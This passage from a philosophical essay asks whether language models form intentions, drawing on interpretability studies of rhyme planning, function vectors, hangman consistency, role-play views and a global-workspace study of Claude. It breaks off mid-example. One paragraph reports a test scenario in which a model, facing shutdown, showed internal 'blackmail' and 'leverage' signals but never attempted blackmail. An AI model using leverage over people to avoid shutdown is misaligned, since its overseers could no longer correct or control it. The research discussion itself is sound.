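That conclusion depends on a broad definition of planning. All the models responded to steering at the last word of the first line, but only Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B responded strongly at the line break. Steering at the last word may only change the model's record of what it has to rhyme with. If someone secretly changed "brick" to "pain" on a poet's page, she would end her next line with "rain" even if she had planned nothing in advance. The effect of steering on the words leading up to the rhyme is better evidence of planning, but it may begin late. In Gemma 2 9B, the parts of the network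 that carry the rhyme forward mostly matter towards the end of the second line.

### Decodable at the line break, but mostly unused

*Where's the Plan?*, a separate study with a similar title, found that probes could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in the larger models of all three families it covered. But in ordinary text, probes predicting the token eight positions ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so the models seem to prepare for rhymes in a way they don't for ordinary text.

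The researchers then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the rhyme in up to 63% of attempts, although the rate varied from 40% to 90% across the five pairs of poems. The swap had almost no effect in any of the other models, including one with 70 billion parameters. Their rhymes still depended on the last word of the first line. A researcher with only the probe results would have concluded that every model had a plan at the line break, and would have been wrong about most of them.

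Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, call a signal a plan only if it causes the model both to produce a particular later word or concept (forward planning) and to write a context that suits that word (backward planning). A model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 fails this test, even though a probe could predict its output far in advance.

They looked for both in the Qwen-3 family, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A model continuing "Someone who handles financial records is" must choose "a" or "an" before it writes "accountant". The smallest models always chose "a". Only the largest reliably chose "an" where it was needed. Its "accountant" features were active before the article, and removing them made "an" less probable. Amplifying such features fivefold also improved the choice of article in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, so these models had a rudimentary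 form of the same mechanism.

These models did little backward planning in couplets. In the larger models, steering the features for a rhyme changed the last word of the line, but the line written under steering suited the new rhyme no better than the original line did. Shortly before the end of the line, features that detect an approaching line ending caused the model to retrieve the rhyme from the first line. This is closer to the poet who looks for a rhyme at the end of the line. The exceptions were mostly short phrases such as "in the night", where a signal for "night" appeared a few words early.

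Maar and colleagues included Qwen-3 models in their study and found lines that led up to the rhyme. Their result may differ from Hanna and Ameisen's because the tests were different. Maar and colleagues removed the first line before asking for the last word, so any hint of the rhyme in the second line could show. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued steering towards the new rhyme, which could hide a weak hint.

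Planning can also vary within one model. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave Gemma-2-2B the line about the carrot. It answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and the signals for "habit" affected the output only at the last word. On programming problems, the same model sometimes planned and sometimes improvised. In one problem it had to sort pairs by their second element, which in Python requires an instruction containing the number 1. A signal for that "1" was already active three tokens before the comma that leads to the 1. Suppressing the signal made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the resulting program failed.

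The evidence for planning is strong in some models and patchy in others, and its strength depends on whether planning a general rhyming sound counts, or only planning a particular word. Larger models tend to plan more. Most of the models in these studies are much smaller than the strongest current ones, so their failures to plan may be weak evidence about what the strongest models do.

### Function vectors

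A plan to write "rabbit" concerns one word, but people also form intentions to do a kind of thing, such as answering every question in French. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found signals that resemble general intentions like this.

If a prompt lists "rich: poor, young: old, big: small, up:", a language model will usually continue with "down", although nobody has told it to give opposites. Todd and colleagues looked for the signal that carries the task. They concentrated on attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. GPT-J, one of the models they studied, has 448 of them. The procedure has four steps:

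1. Run the model on many lists of opposites and record the output of every head at the last token. Average each head's output over the lists.
2. Scramble the examples so that they show no pattern. On one scrambled list, replace a single head's output with its average from the first step, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises. If the probability of "down" rises from 10% to 25%, the head's effect is 0.15.
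3. Repeat this for every head and many tasks, such as translation or naming capitals, and keep the heads with the largest average effect. For GPT-J, Todd and colleagues kept ten.
4. Add up the average outputs of those ten heads on lists of opposites. The sum is the function vector for opposites.

Todd and colleagues then added the function vector to the model's activations while it read a new prompt. Across six tasks, GPT-J answered 5.5% of questions correctly when it saw a word with no examples, and 57.5% with the right function vector added. A Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters went from 8.2% to 83.8%. They counted only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples, so these figures measure how well the vector triggers an ability the model already has. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) describes an alternative method,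 which takes a "task vector" from the model's overall activations rather than from selected heads.

The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J was given the prompt "When I think of the word [X], it usually means", it continued with the opposite of X 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% of the time with it. The effect disappeared when the researchers added the vector in late layers, which suggests that the vector triggers later computation that finds the answer, rather than producing the answer directly.

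One of the test sentences states that the word "can be understood as a synonym for" what follows. The vector still made GPT-J supply the opposite 53% of the time, up from 2% without it, making the sentence false. A person who meant to give opposites would normally notice that the sentence called for a synonym. The vector is effective at producing opposites, but in this case the rest of the sentence did little to reduce its effect.

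Lindsey and colleagues found related signals in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced the features for opposites in English, French and Chinese prompts with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym in the language of each prompt. This worked only when the synonym features were set to about four times their natural strength. Still, the same features produced suitable words in three languages, so they did more than favour a particular token.

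### Williams's mixed verdict

Williams applies the five marks of intention to function vectors and to the rhyme signals. On the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, he calls the result a mixed bag.

Both kinds of signal make the model do what they represent, which is evidence that they have a directive function. Williams sees two complications. First, training may not have favoured the signals because of this effect. Second, a model reads the whole prompt before it writes anything, so a function vector that is active during reading may, at that stage, only describe the pattern in the text. Anscombe's shopping list is similar, since the same words can serve as the detective's record or the shopper's instructions. But people also form intentions before they act on them, so early activity doesn't show that a signal is merely descriptive. A researcher would have to find out what the model later uses the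 signal for.

The signals fit two marks of intention fairly well, in that they concern the future and are abstract. According to Friedman and Duede, Williams finds evidence of signals about words at least ten tokens ahead. This is further ahead than the next word, though very near compared with what an intention to retire concerns. A function vector for opposites is abstract because it doesn't specify which word the model will write.

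The rhyme signals also show some planning. Features for a rhyming sound activate particular words with that sound, which resembles finding a means to an end. The chosen word then constrains the rest of the line. The research on function vectors did not examine how one vector affects another, so it offers less evidence of planning.

Of the marks of intention, commitment has the weakest evidence. At the end of the first line, "rabbit" and "habit" are active together, and both influence what the model writes. An intention to use one word would have ruled out the other. Williams therefore thinks the signals bias the outcome without settling it. He allows that researchers might still find another signal that settles it. But he suspects a more fundamental difference from intention, because these networks always have many features active at once, and a bias may be good enough for their tasks.

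### Keeping a plan B

Friedman and Duede reply that people keep alternatives in view too. Because plans can go wrong, people often carry out plan A in a way that leaves plan B open. A traveller who has settled on the night train may buy a refundable ticket in case he has to fly. The possibility of flying affects which ticket he buys, although he fully intends to take the train. So "habit" staying active while the model writes towards "rabbit" need not count against commitment.

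Commitment to a plan doesn't require forgetting the alternatives, but a backup plan has a different role from the main one. A traveller who plans to take the train, with a flight as backup, flies only if something goes wrong with the train. If a model ends a line with "rabbit" on seven attempts and "habit" on three, nothing need have gone wrong with "rabbit" on those three. Two competing inclinations would explain the pattern just as well as a plan and a backup.

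In the suppression experiment, the model switched to "habit" and wrote a line that suited it. This is limited evidence of a fallback, because suppressing the "rabbit" signal removes plan A from the network instead of blocking it. Someone with two mere wishes would also act on the second if the first disappeared. A more informative test would leave the signal alone and forbid the word "rabbit" in an instruction before the second line. If "habit" is a plan B, it should gain influence under that instruction and have little influence when the model is free to use "rabbit".

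At the line break, the model may still be at a stage that resembles deliberation, when a person would also have several options in mind. Once it has written "His hunger was like a starving", only "rabbit" makes sense. A researcher could check whether the "habit" signal still affects the last word at that point. If it doesn't, the model has settled on a word while writing the line. Researchers who decoded activity in monkeys' LIP faced a similar difficulty, because the event that ended the decision seemed to occur in another part of the brain.

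Friedman and Duede conclude more generally that examining signals in isolation cannot settle such questions. Something is a fallback partly because of how it behaves when circumstances change, and circumstances vary little within one couplet.

### Sampling and choosing

Williams's point about commitment depends partly on randomness, because the software usually draws each word at random from the network's probabilities. Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that such variation is neither choice nor authorship. The paper is about moral responsibility, which in Keshet's view requires an agent that treats its actions as its own, makes commitments and is guided by reasons. Keshet argues that a language model's outputs have none of these features and that any meaning they have comes from people.

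A random draw hardly counts as a choice. If a woman flips a coin to decide where to eat, the coin hasn't chosen a restaurant. But the argument doesn't rule out a choice elsewhere in the process. When Claude wrote the couplet about the carrot, the software always took the most probable word, so the "rabbit" signal shaped the line without any random draw.

The same observation weakens the argument that the network isn't committed to a word because chance affects which word is chosen. If the software were set to always take the most probable word, the couplet would end with "rabbit" every time, even though the network itself would be unchanged. It would be odd if changing a setting outside the network could give it a commitment or take one away.

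What a language model does after a random draw is a more useful guide to whether it is committed than the draw itself. A shopper who faces two identical tins of soup may pick one because of random activity in her brain, much as chance fluctuations may determine when a participant moves in the model of Schurger and colleagues. She shows that she has settled on that tin by putting it in her basket and no longer comparing the two. Similarly, a random draw might start a language model on one line of advice. If the language model then organises the rest of its answer around that advice and doesn't switch to the alternative at the next opportunity, the random start is no objection to calling it committed.

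Keshet also claims that probabilistic mappings from input to output fully characterise how a language model operates. This resembles what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, because a correct description of the mapping doesn't settle whether the network computes it using states that work as intentions do. Whether those states would be enough for moral responsibility is a separate question.

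### Thinking of a secret word

The game of twenty questions offers a direct test of whether a model has settled on something. The host thinks of an object and answers yes-or-no questions until the other player guesses it. A person hosting the game normally keeps one object in mind throughout. A cheat could instead make up each answer, making sure only that some object still fits all of them, and the other player might never notice.

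Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, devised a way to tell these apart. In hangman, the host thinks of a word and shows where each correctly guessed letter occurs. The researchers had a model host the game, stopped partway, and continued from that point in several separate copies of the conversation. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular word that fitted the clues so far. A host with a word in mind should say yes to the word it reveals and no to the others. A model could fail by accepting several words, by denying the word it had revealed and accepting another, or by denying them all.

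Standard chat models failed this test regardless of size, and so did models with a memory system for retrieving old information. The researchers also document failures in the ordinary versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude at the time. In a second game they ran, the model plays a patient with a hidden illness so that a medical student can practise diagnosis. A model that has no fixed illness could mislead the student without either the student or the model detecting the problem.

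Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that an agent which sees only the public conversation cannot do better. Suppose the board shows "_AT", so the word could be "cat" or "hat", and the player guesses H. The host must say yes if the secret is "hat" and no if it is "cat". The conversation so far is identical in both cases, so an agent that relies on it alone has the same probability of saying yes in each and cannot be certain of answering correctly in both.

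The proof applies only if the secret could have been different while the conversation stayed the same. A model that always thinks of "cat" could answer every question correctly without revealing the word early. More realistically, the opening message and the network's fixed weights might together determine a word, which the network could work out again at every turn. But it could not keep a word that it drew at random or wrote down in private reasoning that the software then deleted. The failures in the tests are therefore evidence about how these models behave, not just a consequence of the proof.

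Giving the model a private notepad that it could update and reread at each turn restored its consistency. This supports the view that the models had lacked a lasting record of their choice. But a model could keep a record of its choice without being committed to it, and the test doesn't show whether the host would quietly replace "cat" with "hat" if doing so helped it win.

The rhyme experiments avoid this problem because the model writes the whole line in one reply and can use the activations from the line break when producing every later token. A model may therefore follow a plan for eight words but fail to keep a secret across messages.

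### Networks that learn by acting

Some theories hold that a signal gets its function from training. On these theories, a "rabbit" signal that developed in pretraining looks more like a forecast than a directive, because it helped the model predict other people's text. Williams notes that the signal's ability to make the model write "rabbit" in its own text later might then be a convenient side effect.

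Some game-playing networks learn differently, by making moves and receiving a reward when they succeed. One game a network can learn this way is Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse to get each onto a marked square. Nainani and colleagues mention experiments that probed networks for representations of what lies ahead in Sokoban and chess. *Where's the Plan?* cites evidence by Jenner and colleagues, from inside a chess-playing network, that the network had learned to look ahead.

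Suppose a researcher decodes "push the left box upwards" from a Sokoban network several moves before the push, and changing this signal changes the network's route. If the network learned by playing, training probably strengthened the signal because it led to pushes that solved puzzles. On a theory that derives function from selection, the signal's function is to bring about the push. The case for calling it directive is therefore stronger than for a "rabbit" signal that developed only because it predicted other people's rhymes.

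The case for calling a signal in a game-playing network an intention depends on how the network was trained rather than on the game. Othello-GPT learned from lists of legal moves and received no reward for winning. A signal for a future move in such a network would arise from the same kind of training as a signal for a future word in a pretrained language model. The case for attributing intentions to a chess network that only learned to predict human players' moves would likewise be no stronger than for a language model.

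Pretraining may also put less pressure on a network to plan. Hanna and Ameisen point out that if a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" during pretraining, the training text still supplies the correct "an", and the model continues from there. They suggest that reinforcement learning in which a model learns from the consequences of its own outputs may put more pressure on it to plan.

Many language models are now also trained with rewards after pretraining, so they differ from game players in degree. There is some evidence that this later training affects planning. Maar and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions planned more than the same models did after pretraining alone. Nainani and colleagues found that the pretrained version of Gemma-2-2B also planned, but did worse on problems that required planning, and they concluded that later training refined an existing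 ability. A signal might therefore begin as a forecast of the model's text and come to direct that text once the model is rewarded for what it writes. However, part of instruction training consists of imitating example answers, where the model is again given the right words. To attribute the signal's new function to the later training, researchers would have to show that the signal grew stronger when the model's own answers earned rewards.

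An account of function that ignores training would treat the two kinds of network more alike. On one such account, which Williams mentions in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, a component's function is its causal role in producing the system's behaviour. A signal that helps a chatbot finish a couplet could then have the function of producing the rhyme, even if training never rewarded the chatbot for rhyming.

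Learning by acting wouldn't guarantee commitment either. People benefit from sticking to their plans partly because reconsidering them takes time and effort. A network that does the same amount of computation at every move would save none by sticking to its plan. But in some games, switching plans can do lasting harm. In Sokoban the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in the wrong corner stays there. A network that switched between two good plans halfway through could end up unable to complete either, and training should discourage this. To test for commitment, a researcher could wait until the network has started on one of two equally good routes, then make the other very slightly shorter. A network that follows the best route at each moment would switch, whereas a committed one would carry on unless the saving was large enough to justify switching.

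## Whose intention is it: the network's, a character's or another person's?

A plan decoded from a network may be somebody else's, like the fictional detective's decision to leave Vienna. A novelist who writes about a poisoner has to keep his plan in mind, because it determines which shop he visits and what he tells the chemist. A mind-reader would find the poison, the victim and the date in her thoughts, and changing those thoughts would change the book. But she intends to finish a novel, not to poison anyone.

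### Other people's aims

Representing other people's intentions should help a language model predict text, because people wrote most of the text it learns from. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that a model can predict how a document continues only if it infers something about what the author believes and wants. He illustrates this with an invented encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe one set of statements, some believe another, and some believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has a single, unnamed author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles. A linear probe on the network's state partway through an article then identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. When he started the network in the average state for the first type of author, 89% of the articles it generated contained that type's statements.

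The signal for the author's type was therefore decodable and could control the text. Yet Andreas says that the network as a whole is clearly not an agent with something to communicate, since one article it writes may contradict the next. If anyone holds the beliefs in an article, it is the imagined author. He describes a similar case with real text, in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews. One neuron indicated whether the reviewer liked the product, and fixing its value made the network write favourable or hostile reviews of products it had never bought.

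Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied how models represent the aims of the person they are talking to. The messages in each pair presented a project in the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now," but differed in an earlier sentence that indicated whether the sender wanted recognition or criticism. Kwon trained probes on seven wordings of that sentence and tested them on an eighth. In all six models, the probes identified the sender's aim every time, while a classifier that saw only the words did no better than chance. Three of the models still offered feedback to 35–43% of the people who wanted only recognition. Steering reduced that share to 2–15%.

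Those three models represented what the sender wanted and often did something else, just as a person might know that a friend wants praise and still criticise the birdhouse. The steering result doesn't establish that the signal was an intention to give praise. A model trained to be helpful usually does what it believes the user wants, so strengthening that belief would have the same effect.

### One plan, two possible owners

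A helpful assistant is a poor test case because "the user intends this" and "I will do this" tend to lead to the same behaviour, whereas in a contest they lead to different behaviour. Suppose a model is playing a two-player board game about racing to build railway lines, and a probe decodes "build the line to Vienna". Strengthening that signal should make the model block the route if it represents the opponent's plan, and lay track towards Vienna if it represents the model's own. The researcher would give the plan to each player in half of the games, and check that a probe for the model's own plans doesn't respond when only the opponent has one.

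The network might also use one signal for the plan and another for whose plan it is. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) cites evidence that emotions work somewhat like this. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same directions encode an emotion whether the user, a third person or the assistant has it. If plans work this way, a probe for the plan alone couldn't identify its owner. The researcher would have to find the signal that assigns the plan to a player and change only that. If she has the right signal, the model should stop blocking the line and start building it.

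This test doesn't work if the model writes both players' moves, as a novelist would. Both plans then guide the text in the same way, and we have to ask who the "I" in "I will do this" refers to.

### Network, character and deployed system

The intention could belong to at least three things: the network, the character or the deployed system. The network is a fixed set of weights that a company may run for thousands of users at once. It may be recommending the train in one conversation and the plane in another, so it is hard to say that the network itself intends either. The character is the helpful assistant whose lines the network writes. The deployed system includes the network and the software that picks the tokens, saves notes between conversations and carries out instructions such as booking a ticket.

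The computer scientist Murray Shanahan and colleagues argue in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that we should think of a chatbot as playing a character. An actor who plays Macbeth does not intend to kill the king, and on this view a decoded intention belongs to the assistant character only in the sense that the murder plot belongs to Macbeth. They add that the network need not settle on one character, because several may fit the conversation so far, as several objects may fit the answers in a game of twenty questions. They also warn that a system playing a character bent on survival could still do real harm if it can act in the world.

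The comparison with an actor is imperfect because an actor has intentions of his own, including the intention to pretend. If the network has no intentions outside its role, nobody is pretending. The character's decisions can also have real effects. An actor who stabs the king on stage kills no one, but when a chatbot's character decides to book a ticket and the software books it, the booking is real.

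Chalmers takes a different view in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025). He describes chatbots as having "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". A system has these if its behaviour is best interpreted as that of something with beliefs and desires, whether or not it has any experience. He argues that a network thoroughly trained into a particular assistant makes an agent with these states real, rather than merely pretending to be one. He identifies that agent with something tied to the conversation rather than with the network or the hardware, because two conversations on one network can have conflicting aims and one conversation can move between machines.

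A defender of the role-play view could reply that a good enough actor playing Macbeth also behaves like a murderer throughout the play. We can tell he is acting from how he behaves offstage, but it is unclear what would count as offstage for a chatbot. A more practical difficulty for Chalmers is that an agent tied to one conversation could not by itself carry out an intention to do something next week.

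The intention could belong to the deployed system. Suppose the system saves the note "Book the night train on Friday if the fare drops", and on Friday a new run of the network reads the note and buys the ticket. The intention has lasted all week, although the activations from the first conversation have not, and it could have lasted even if the company had replaced the network on Wednesday. The note functions as an intention only if later runs treat the matter as settled, look up fares and decline conflicting bookings. A researcher who probed a single run would see only part of this process.

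### Do a model's words need an intention behind them?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that what language models write is meaningless, even if people can learn from it. They reason that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models lack those intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with cases of ambiguity. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and reasonably takes her to mean that, which would make her statement true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would call her statement false, which suggests that her intention determines what she said. Similarly, "Malik is quite tall" may be true if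 the speaker means tall for a five-year-old and false if she means tall for a human being. They extend the argument to all words, because any sound or mark could have belonged to a different language.

In support of the second premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models trained only on text have no information about the things that words refer to. A common reply is that people can refer to Aristotle without having met him, by using the name as others do, and that models could do the same. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that this sometimes works. If Sita overhears a remark about a bat and repeats it without knowing which kind was meant, the first speaker's intention determines which kind her report is about. But when a model writes a new sentence about a bat, there may be no particular speaker whose intention could determine this.

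Another reply is that a state inside the network could select a word's meaning, as Sita's intention does. Suppose a model writes "A bat is stuck in the window" and then advises leaving the window open at dusk. A researcher finds a signal for the animal and replaces it with one for sports equipment, and the model now suggests fetching a ladder. The first signal had selected one of the two meanings, regardless of how a reader understood the sentence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that it only connected the word "bat" with words like "dusk". Whether it did more depends on what gives an internal state its content, and the ambiguity cases don't settle that. Their claim about text is also out of date for models that process images, though seeing pictures of bats may not be enough for a model to refer to bats.

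If their first premise is right, the role-play view matters a great deal to whether the assistant's words have meaning. A novelist's intentions can give meaning to what her characters say. But if the assistant is a character and the network behind it intends nothing, the assistant has no novelist whose intentions could give its words meaning.

### Does an intention have to be available throughout the system?

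A signal could influence what a network writes and still be too isolated to count as the system's intention. If Bratman is right that a person's intention guides their other decisions, we might require the signal to be available to many different processes in the network.

The global workspace theory of consciousness describes this kind of availability. It holds that many specialised processes run in parallel in the brain, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace they can all read from. In a study Anthropic published in July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They took no position on whether the model has experiences.

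They started with what the model is ready to say. For each layer, they calculated how a tiny change in the activations would affect the final layer, at the same token and at later ones, and averaged the effects over 1,000 prompts. Leaving out a rescaling step, the token scores are then

scores = W·J·h

where h is the list of activations, J is the table of average effects, and W is the table that the network uses to turn its final layer into a score for each token. This gives one direction in the activations for every token. Moving along the direction for "rugby" makes the model more likely, on average, to say "rugby" now or later. The averaging filters out signals that lead to the word only in one particular context. Typically, about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at once, and together they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations.

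These directions affect what the model says by construction, but Gurnee and colleagues found that the model also uses them in reasoning it doesn't write down. They swapped the strengths of two directions and changed nothing else. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending of the next line from "coming fight" to "morning light". In another test, the model had been choosing option A. It read that the latest result had made it happy or sad, and had to decide whether to repeat its choice or switch. Swapping the signals for "repeat" and "switch" reversed its choice in both cases. A signal for "repeat" or "switch" looks more like an intention than a signal for a coming word does, because the model still had to work out which letter the strategy required.

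Some apparently purposeful behaviour did not depend on these signals. When the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced the "Spanish" signal with the "French" one, it said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. If intentions have to be widely available, we may have to say that the model did not intend to write in Spanish. That seems too strict, since a bilingual person speaks Spanish intentionally without thinking about it.

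A signal can be widely available without being an intention. In one scenario, the model read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. Signals for "blackmail" and "leverage" became active before it replied, but it never attempted blackmail in 180 undisturbed runs on six versions of the scenario. The signals may have represented an option it did not take, or what the emails made possible.

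Anthropic also published invited responses from outside experts, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One response describes an experiment in which the model read about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, then had to name either the country or a different one. Removing the signal for "France" from the earlier workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but it made the model fail to avoid the name about five times as often. The signal helped the model avoid saying "France", so an active signal for a word is not always an intention to say it.

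### What the commentators doubted

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, call the study a landmark. But they point out that the model has no body, no self-sustaining activity and no lasting memory of events. It therefore probably has no sense of being the same self over time. This is a problem for intentions about the distant future, because someone has to carry them out later. Saved notes would supply some of the missing memory.

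Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study possible consciousness in AI, accept that some of the model's signals are unusually available for reasoning and report. They are less sure that these signals form a single stream. If some are available for arithmetic and others for creative writing, through separate mechanisms, there is less reason to attribute them all to one agent. They also don't know what the conscious subject would be, if there were one. It could be a single pass through the network, which produces one token, or a whole conversation. The same uncertainty applies to intentions, though a single pass seems far too short for most of them.

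Nanda and two junior researchers repeated parts of the study on Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller open model. He considers the core findings confirmed, but the poetry and arithmetic results did not replicate, possibly because of experimental error or the model's lower capability. The method's evidence for planned rhymes therefore comes only from Claude so far. For questions that need two steps of factual recall, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step. Nanda finds the repeat-or-switch result especially convincing because he can't see why else the model would represent a strategy at the end of the user's message.

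### The assistant's point of view

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the model with an earlier version that had not yet been trained as an assistant. Both were given a message in which a user said they had taken 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and that their pain was gone. As the models processed the message, the assistant model had active signals for "unsafe" and "dangerous", while the earlier version had signals for "pain" and "now". Training had apparently led the network to assess the user's words from the assistant's point of view before the assistant's turn to speak.

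When instructions told the trained model to play a demon, a poet or one of 38 other characters, signals for "fictional" and "disclaimer" often became active at the start of its turn, but not when the instructions said it was Claude. This is some evidence against treating the assistant as just another character that the network plays. A sceptic could answer that the network has learned which character is the usual one and marks the others as departures, which it could do without having any intentions.

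One experiment comes close to separating the model's own preferences from another person's. The researchers asked the model to choose between two options, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, and later forced it to begin an answer by picking the one it had rejected. A signal for "BUT" became strongly active. It was much weaker when the forced answer got another person's preference wrong, for instance by having a campaigner against high living costs choose more expensive food. So the signal seems to be linked to the model's own preferences. Yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had rejected, so if the signal was an objection, it had little influence on what the model did.

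### Disowning a word

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can distinguish words they meant to say from words someone else inserted into their responses. Lindsey asked a model to respond to a sentence with the first word that came to mind, but wrote the answer for it, for example "bread". Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Normally the model answered that it was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the exchange with a signal for "bread" added to the activations for the original sentence, before the answer. This time the model more often answered that it had meant to say the word, and made up a reason why it had come to mind.

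Lindsey tried this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. The model less often said it hadn't meant the forced word when the planted signal matched that word than when it matched a random one. Planting the matching signal after the answer, while the model read the question about whether it had meant the word, had no similar effect, so the result was not just due to the signal being present when the model answered that question. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly.

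The text was the same with and without the planted signal, so the model could not have decided whether it had meant the word just by rereading the conversation and judging whether the word was a likely answer. It must also have used information from its earlier activations. Lindsey interprets this as the model checking a prior intention. The planted signal might instead have changed how the model understood the sentence, so that "bread" seemed a more natural response. The model could still copy the sentence out correctly, but that rules out only a drastic change.

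The planted signal may not have been an intention. Lindsey derived it from activations recorded when the model was about to talk about bread, but it could equally represent thinking about bread. Someone who has been thinking about bread all morning might also believe that she meant to say the word. To tell these apart, a researcher could instruct the model not to say "bread", plant the signal, and then force the model to say the word. A model that keeps track of what it meant to say should deny that it meant to say "bread", even though it was thinking about bread.

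Lindsey stresses that these abilities are unreliable and that planted signals put models in an unnatural state. The test also worked best at a different layer than Lindsey's other self-report tests, which suggests several narrow mechanisms rather than a general ability to inspect intentions. Lindsey leaves open whether models tie such states to the assistant in particular. Lindsey planted the signal while the model was reading the user's sentence, yet the model later treated the word as its own. A follow-up could present the same thought of bread as the user's in some conversations and as the assistant's in others. If the model claimed the word equally often in both, it would have access to what it had represented earlier but not to whose thought it was.

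## Can behaviour settle what internal evidence leaves open?

People attribute intentions to one another without examining anyone's brain. Someone who sees a man check a timetable, pack a bag and run for the night train can conclude that he intends to catch it. Some philosophers think that having an intention is just a matter of behaving in such ways. If they are right, researchers should study what a language model does to find out what it intends, and may not need to settle the disputes about decoded signals.

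### The intentional stance

The best-known version of this view is Daniel Dennett's. One could in principle predict a chess computer's next move by calculating how electricity will flow through its circuits, or by working through its program line by line. But it is usually far easier to assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and then ask what a sensible player would do. Dennett calls this strategy the intentional stance. In his view, a system really has beliefs and desires if the strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail.

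In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) compare this view, interpretationism, with representationalism, which requires an inner state with the right content and role. For an interpretationist, a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote those goals, so an observer has to work out both together. If a woman walks to platform 3 while the Vienna train waits at platform 5, she may want to go somewhere else, or she may want the Vienna train and believe it is at platform 3.

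Some of the best behavioural evidence about language models comes from coding agents, which are models with access to tools such as code editors. They break a request into parts, write code across several files, run tests and try something else when a test fails. Many write out a list of steps and then follow it. An interpretationist would naturally say that such an agent has a plan.

Goldstein and Levinstein see some complications. The user sets the agent's goal, and many agents start each session with no memory of the last. What looks like a single goal may also be a mixture of tendencies from different stages of training and from the instructions in the prompt. The goal's source doesn't matter much, since an employee who books a ticket because her boss asked her to still intends to book it. The mixture is a more serious problem, because an observer who attributes one goal to the agent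 will make wrong predictions when the tendencies favour different actions.

They consider instability potentially the most serious threat. A small change in a prompt's wording can make a model behave very differently, which is hard to reconcile with a settled aim. One reply is that each conversation contains a separate agent, so one may want to win at chess and another to write a good poem. Another is that the varying answers all serve a stable aim, such as pleasing the user, and that the model sometimes says things it doesn't believe. But almost any answer could be an attempt to please someone, and if answers can also be insincere, this second explanation is hard to disprove without evidence of what the model believes besides what it says.

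Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the behavioural evidence is suggestive but not decisive. They expect representationalists to face an easier task, because researchers have complete access to a network's inner workings, whereas behavioural evidence is thinner for language models than for people. But instability is a problem for representationalists too, since a state that guides a model's answers under one wording and has no effect under another hardly plays the role of an intention.

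### If the outcome were certain anyway

Observers can also change the situation and see how the system responds. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define intention by whether an agent would still have a reason to act if its action made no difference to a given outcome.

In one of their examples, Louis considers planting a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus is about to have lunch with Sibella. Rufus stands between Louis and an inheritance. Louis values Rufus's death at 100 and going to jail at −200, and doesn't care whether Sibella dies. Suppose the bomb is sure to kill both, and Louis thinks he has a 10% chance of going to jail. Planting the bomb is then worth 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 80 to him, and staying at home is worth 0.

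Now suppose Rufus will die that day whatever Louis does. Staying at home becomes worth 100, which is more than 80, so Louis no longer has a reason to plant the bomb. By the definition, he intended Rufus's death. If instead Sibella will die anyway, staying at home is still worth 0 and Louis still plants the bomb. He foresaw her death but did not intend it.

In another version, Louis values each death at 50. Planting the bomb is again worth 80, and the table gives the value of staying at home in both versions:

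| What happens without the bomb | Louis wants only Rufus dead | Louis wants both dead |
|---|---|---|
| Neither dies | 0 | 0 |
| Rufus dies | 100 | 50 |
| Sibella dies | 0 | 50 |
| Both die | 100 | 100 |

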